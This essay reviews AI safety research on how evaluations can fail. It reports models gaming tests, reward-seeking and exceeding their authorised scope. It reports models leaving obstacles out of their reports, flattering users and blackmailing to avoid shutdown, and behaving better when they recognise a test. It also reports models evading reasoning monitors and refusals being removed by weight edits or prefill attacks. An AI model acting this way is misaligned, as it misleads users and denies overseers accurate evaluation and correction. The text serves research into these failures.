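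Much of the explanation seems to lie in what models learned before the fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would become. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in the original model that corresponds to a kind of character, and tests whether these directions cause the misalignment. Blocking them during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and strengthening them in a model with no fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

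These results support the persona selection model and extend Bai and colleagues' conjecture about RLHF to the training that undoes it. If safety training mainly makes one existing character more likely, a small amount of other training can make a different one more likely. A small amount of training would also be able to bring back the first character, and Betley and colleagues report that brief further training on harmless examples notably reduces the misalignment.

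### Whether editing a model is a fair test

One objection to testing safety training by changing a model's parameters is that people who chat with the model cannot change them. Someone who can change them can alter almost any behavior, including behavior nobody would call superficial. GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before fine-tuning and did so more than 80% of the time afterwards, but this does not mean the original model was unreliable at writing secure code. A refusal that depends on one internal signal could likewise be reliable, provided the signal appears whenever it should.

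Qi and colleagues' results support the objection, because their deeper training improved resistance to attacks on the input far more than resistance to editing. The retrained Llama 2 resisted planted openings but remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. Arditi and colleagues' results also support it. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Qwen models and ran them without their standard written instructions, the two models stopped refusing about equally often. But a strong attack on the input worked more than twice as often on Qwen as on Llama 2. The comparison is imperfect, because both models had their standard instructions during the input attack, and Llama 2's included explicit safety guidelines.

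Editing a model's internals can reveal a weakness that an input can also exploit. Arditi and colleagues found that one type of attack, which adds optimised text to a request, suppressed the same refusal signal they had removed by editing. Attacks that supply the first words of the model's reply exploit the shallow safety training that Qi and colleagues measured, also without changing any parameters. In these cases, the internal measurement explains why the unedited model fails. The ease of removing a signal does not alone show how often a user could suppress it with words.

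Companies fine-tune many models for their own work, and anyone can modify an open-weight model. An ordinary customer who trains a model on harmless summaries could unintentionally cause a failure like the rise from 1.5% to 23.4%.

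## Tests of behaviour when nobody is attacking

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol with its toolkit, but the model cheated on ordinary software tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models before release, detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same agent software. In one task the model slipped code into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR cautions that the wording of its prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

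A model can resist attacks and still act against its developers' aims in everyday work, by cheating, flattering users or hiding problems. A refusal benchmark would miss this behaviour because the user has asked for nothing harmful.

### Questionnaires written by language models

Anthropic published the first large study of such behaviour, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, in December 2022. Its lead author, Ethan Perez, had also led DeepMind's work on automated attacks. Perez, Ringer and colleagues had language models write 154 sets of test questions, so testing for many behaviours took little effort.

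To test for a trait such as a desire for power, the researchers had one model write statements that a person with the trait would agree with and others that the person would reject. Another model filtered out poor examples. The researchers then asked the model under test whether it agreed with each statement. Crowdworkers who checked the questions found them highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels.

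The test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, used short model-written biographies of invented users. Each biography revealed the user's opinions and ended with a question about politics, philosophy or AI research. A model that ignored the biography would give the same answer to everyone. The largest models tested, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's views in more than 90% of their answers to the philosophy and AI research questions.

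Sycophancy increased with model size, but the amount of RLHF made little difference. Pretrained models with no RLHF were about as sycophantic, so RLHF neither created nor removed the problem. The preference models also tended to score agreeable answers higher, which rewarded the policy for continuing to agree.

RLHF did make some other answers worse. Models with more RLHF expressed a stronger desire to avoid being shut down, and stronger political views on gun rights and immigration. Larger models also expressed more interest in acquiring resources and in protecting their goals from change. Four months earlier, Anthropic had reported that RLHF models, up to the same maximum size, were harder to attack the larger they were. A larger model could therefore score better under attack while giving worse answers to these questionnaires.

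### Answers and actions

A model's answers to questions about shutdown may not match what it would do if faced with shutdown. Its training data includes many stories about machines that want to survive, and it may repeat their sentiments without any tendency to act on them. Conversely, a developer could train a model to give reassuring answers to such questions without changing how it behaves when it has tools and a deadline.

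In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) argue for testing how models behave under realistic pressure instead of relying on what they claim they would do. They put 24 models through 904 scenarios with conflicting instructions, simulated tools and conversations that escalate over several turns. Human raters checked that the scenarios were realistic. Even the best models had weaknesses in particular categories, including honesty, manipulation and willingness to accept correction.

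Some models have also acted in ways that resemble the questionnaire answers about shutdown. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's 2025 experiments, in which models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. It adds new cases in which agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled data. These case studies used constructed scenarios, so they show that the behaviour can occur but not how often it occurs in normal use.

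### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A model's reasons are often unclear from its behaviour. It may keep a promise because its developers want honesty, or because it expects honesty to score well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as automatic code tests or a preference model.

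Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how an AI model responded, so the copies had no example to imitate. If both copies behave as the grader supposedly prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the leadership's.

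The researchers avoided the simpler method of stating both preferences in a prompt because models often recognise such a prompt as a test. In one example, a model chose the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that choice. The researchers also had to give the grader and users conflicting preferences, because when they described only the grader's preference, a model could reasonably assume that users wanted the same thing.

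They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could finish the coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each version broke it:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
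|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished had little effect on it, while learning that the grader wanted honesty had a large one. The late version seems to have behaved from the start as though finishing was what counted. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to a regulator.

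Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding habits with no moral significance, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They tested four stages of the run on 14 kinds of task. On average, the later versions followed the grader more often when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or even an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other authorities, the results changed little during training. If the later versions had only become better at absorbing documents, those results would probably have changed too.

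### How far the result extends to RLHF

The method also gave sensible results on models whose history was known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained an open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. In one style test, the original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86. A cheating version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

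The method worked less well on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please users. On three of four tests, it still slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think they had not trained it thoroughly enough, but the documents about graders may also have been more persuasive than those about users. Such a bias could distort the results for a single model, but it would not easily explain a change between two stages of the o3 run, because both received the same documents.

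The o3 results come from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the increase was clear on only two of the four main tests. They also describe unfinished versions, not the o3 that OpenAI released after safety training. Højmark and colleagues worry that such training might only teach a reward-seeking model which situations call for honesty. Earlier work gives this some preliminary support, since training against deception generalised less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

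Reinforcement learning can thus make a model more responsive to its grader, at least when the reward comes from automatic checks on code. RLHF uses the same kind of optimisation with a preference model as the grader, so it could have the same effect. Sycophancy and over-optimisation are not evidence that it does, because a model can learn to flatter users, or to repeat phrases that a preference model scores well, without having any beliefs about a grader.

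The missing experiment would apply the method at several stages of an RLHF run, using documents about what the preference model rewards. It would need to use conversations as well as code. Højmark and colleagues point out that a chat model trained with RLHF may be most aware of rewards in conversation, which their coding tests did not cover.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The mathematical framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is working out what the grader rewards.

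A simplified case with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose a model receives 1,000 training updates, spread evenly over D environments. In each environment, a local habit and reward-seeking score equally well. Each update multiplies the weight of both by 1.01, but the habit gains only from updates in its own environment, while reward-seeking gains from all of them. If reward-seeking starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 against each habit, then:

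final odds = (1 / 1,000) × 1.01^(1,000 × (1 − 1/D))

With one environment the odds stay at 1 to 1,000. With two they improve to about 1 to 7, and with ten to about 8 to 1, although the total amount of training is the same.

*Physics of RL* studies the same question in a toy model and concludes that reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. The boundary for takeover is roughly a straight line when the starting probability of reward-seeking and the variety of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales, and a tenfold cut in the starting probability can be offset by about a tenfold increase in variety.

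If this is right, it complicates the usual remedy for gaps in safety training, which is to cover more situations. Wider coverage removes shortcuts that work only in a few situations, but a reward-seeking model would score well in the new ones too. But the toy calculations leave out a good deal. Reasoning about a grader takes computation and can go wrong, so a simple habit may score better in many environments. Højmark and colleagues' results are consistent with the mechanism but do not test it, because they did not vary how diverse the training was.

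### Cheating, flattery and unreported obstacles in 2026

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing what the task intended. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as a known risk of reinforcement learning when developers design training tasks carelessly. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
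|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |

The two Gemini models came out within a week of each other, so a developer's latest models can differ widely on this measure. The first three models rank in the same order in Gray Swan's jailbreak tests, but three models from two companies are very weak evidence that the two kinds of safety go together, and GPT-5.6 Sol is a counterexample.

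Gemini 4 Hydrogen also scored 17.0% on Gray Swan's sycophancy test and 30.7% on its test for dark patterns, which are manipulative ways of steering users. Comparing the sycophancy figure with the 90% from 2022 cannot show progress, because researchers use "sycophancy" for different behaviours. The 2022 test measured only agreement with opinions the user had revealed. Cheng, Yu and colleagues built a benchmark called ELEPHANT to capture subtler cases, such as protecting a user's flattering self-image, and found high rates in all 11 models they tested. A model could stop echoing users' political opinions and still assure them that they had behaved well in a quarrel.

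OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 in coding tasks. It later built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning to it that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The size of the test also matters, because a model that passes 100 independent trials could still fail about 3% of the time.

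Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests in November 2026. But on the "Blocker Deception" test in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the new models more often left out known obstacles when they reported on their work. For example, an agent might find that a file it needs is missing and hand over the result without saying so. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

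When a model fails to report an obstacle, it can do more damage than if it had openly refused, since the user has no reason to check the work. Human feedback may encourage this error, because a rater who cannot see that a file is missing may prefer a confident report to one that mentions a problem. No published result shows that human feedback caused the omissions in GPT-6.2, which also had many other kinds of training.

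### Models that recognise a test

All these measurements assume that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of samples and recognised that it was in a test of alignment in 14%. Apollo Research therefore could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in its tests than it would in use. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples at high reasoning effort. The tasks and definitions may have differed, so the figures for the two models do not measure the size of the increase. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* records still more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

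More direct evidence comes from changing what a model is told. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task that offered an easy way to cheat. It said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

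If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the measured rate of bad behaviour is a mixture:

measured rate = w × rate when aware + (1 − w) × rate when unaware

Here w is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. If the model cheats in 7% of the runs it recognises as tests and 34% of the others, the measured rate is 20.5% when w is 50% and 9.7% when w is 90%. A developer would see measured cheating fall by about half, although the model had only become better at spotting tests and would still cheat 34% of the time in real use.

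Fable 5.2 may be a partial example. It cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it exploited a flaw in the scoring method of a more ordinary programming task. It also misdescribed some of its solutions, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code. peralice thought that, apart from the obvious traps, Fable 5.2 lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

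Researchers can look for awareness of being tested in a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is incomplete. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of Claude Opus 4.8 in which a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs that the model was tracking a grader in about 5% of training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning in those episodes mentioned grading. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

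Awareness of being tested can also make a model's behaviour look worse. A model that takes a scenario for a game may misbehave because nothing seems to be at stake, which could explain some of the blackmail in constructed scenarios. Some models use their awareness to cheat. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then found the answers online and decoded them.

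Højmark and colleagues' method avoids part of the problem, because the beliefs come from training and the test prompt does not mention them. The researchers are unsure how long this advantage will last, since a more capable model might notice that someone had planted the beliefs and hide its reaction.

### Comparison with resistance to attack

Resistance to attack has improved where companies have worked hardest on it, though not steadily. Jailbreak resistance fell while OpenAI was developing GPT-6.2, and the company had to adjust which high-risk requests the models refuse.

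Tests without an attacker show no consistent trend. GPT-6 Astra kept to its authorised scope far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 on the task that peralice used, even without the added sentence. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's models became more likely to omit obstacles. Reward-seeking grew during the only training run measured this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, interprets even the unchanged scores as a decline, because he expects that as models improve, tests will become more misleading and the models will be given harder tasks. His argument is about what the scores would show if models could not recognise tests, and nobody has the data to settle it.

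Part of the difference arises because much of the recent gain against attackers comes from classifiers outside the model. These classifiers have nothing to flag in a flattering reply or a report that does not mention that a file was missing. Developers can write monitors for cheating, but a monitor needs information about what the task required and what the agent did. Users therefore depend more on the model's training in everyday work.

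A clean result on these tests is harder to interpret than a successful attack in red teaming. If an expert gets usable instructions for an attack out of a model, the safeguard has failed, whether or not the model suspected a test. An agent that completes 25 scenarios without cheating may be behaving as it usually does, or it may have recognised the scenarios as tests, and its score would be the same either way.
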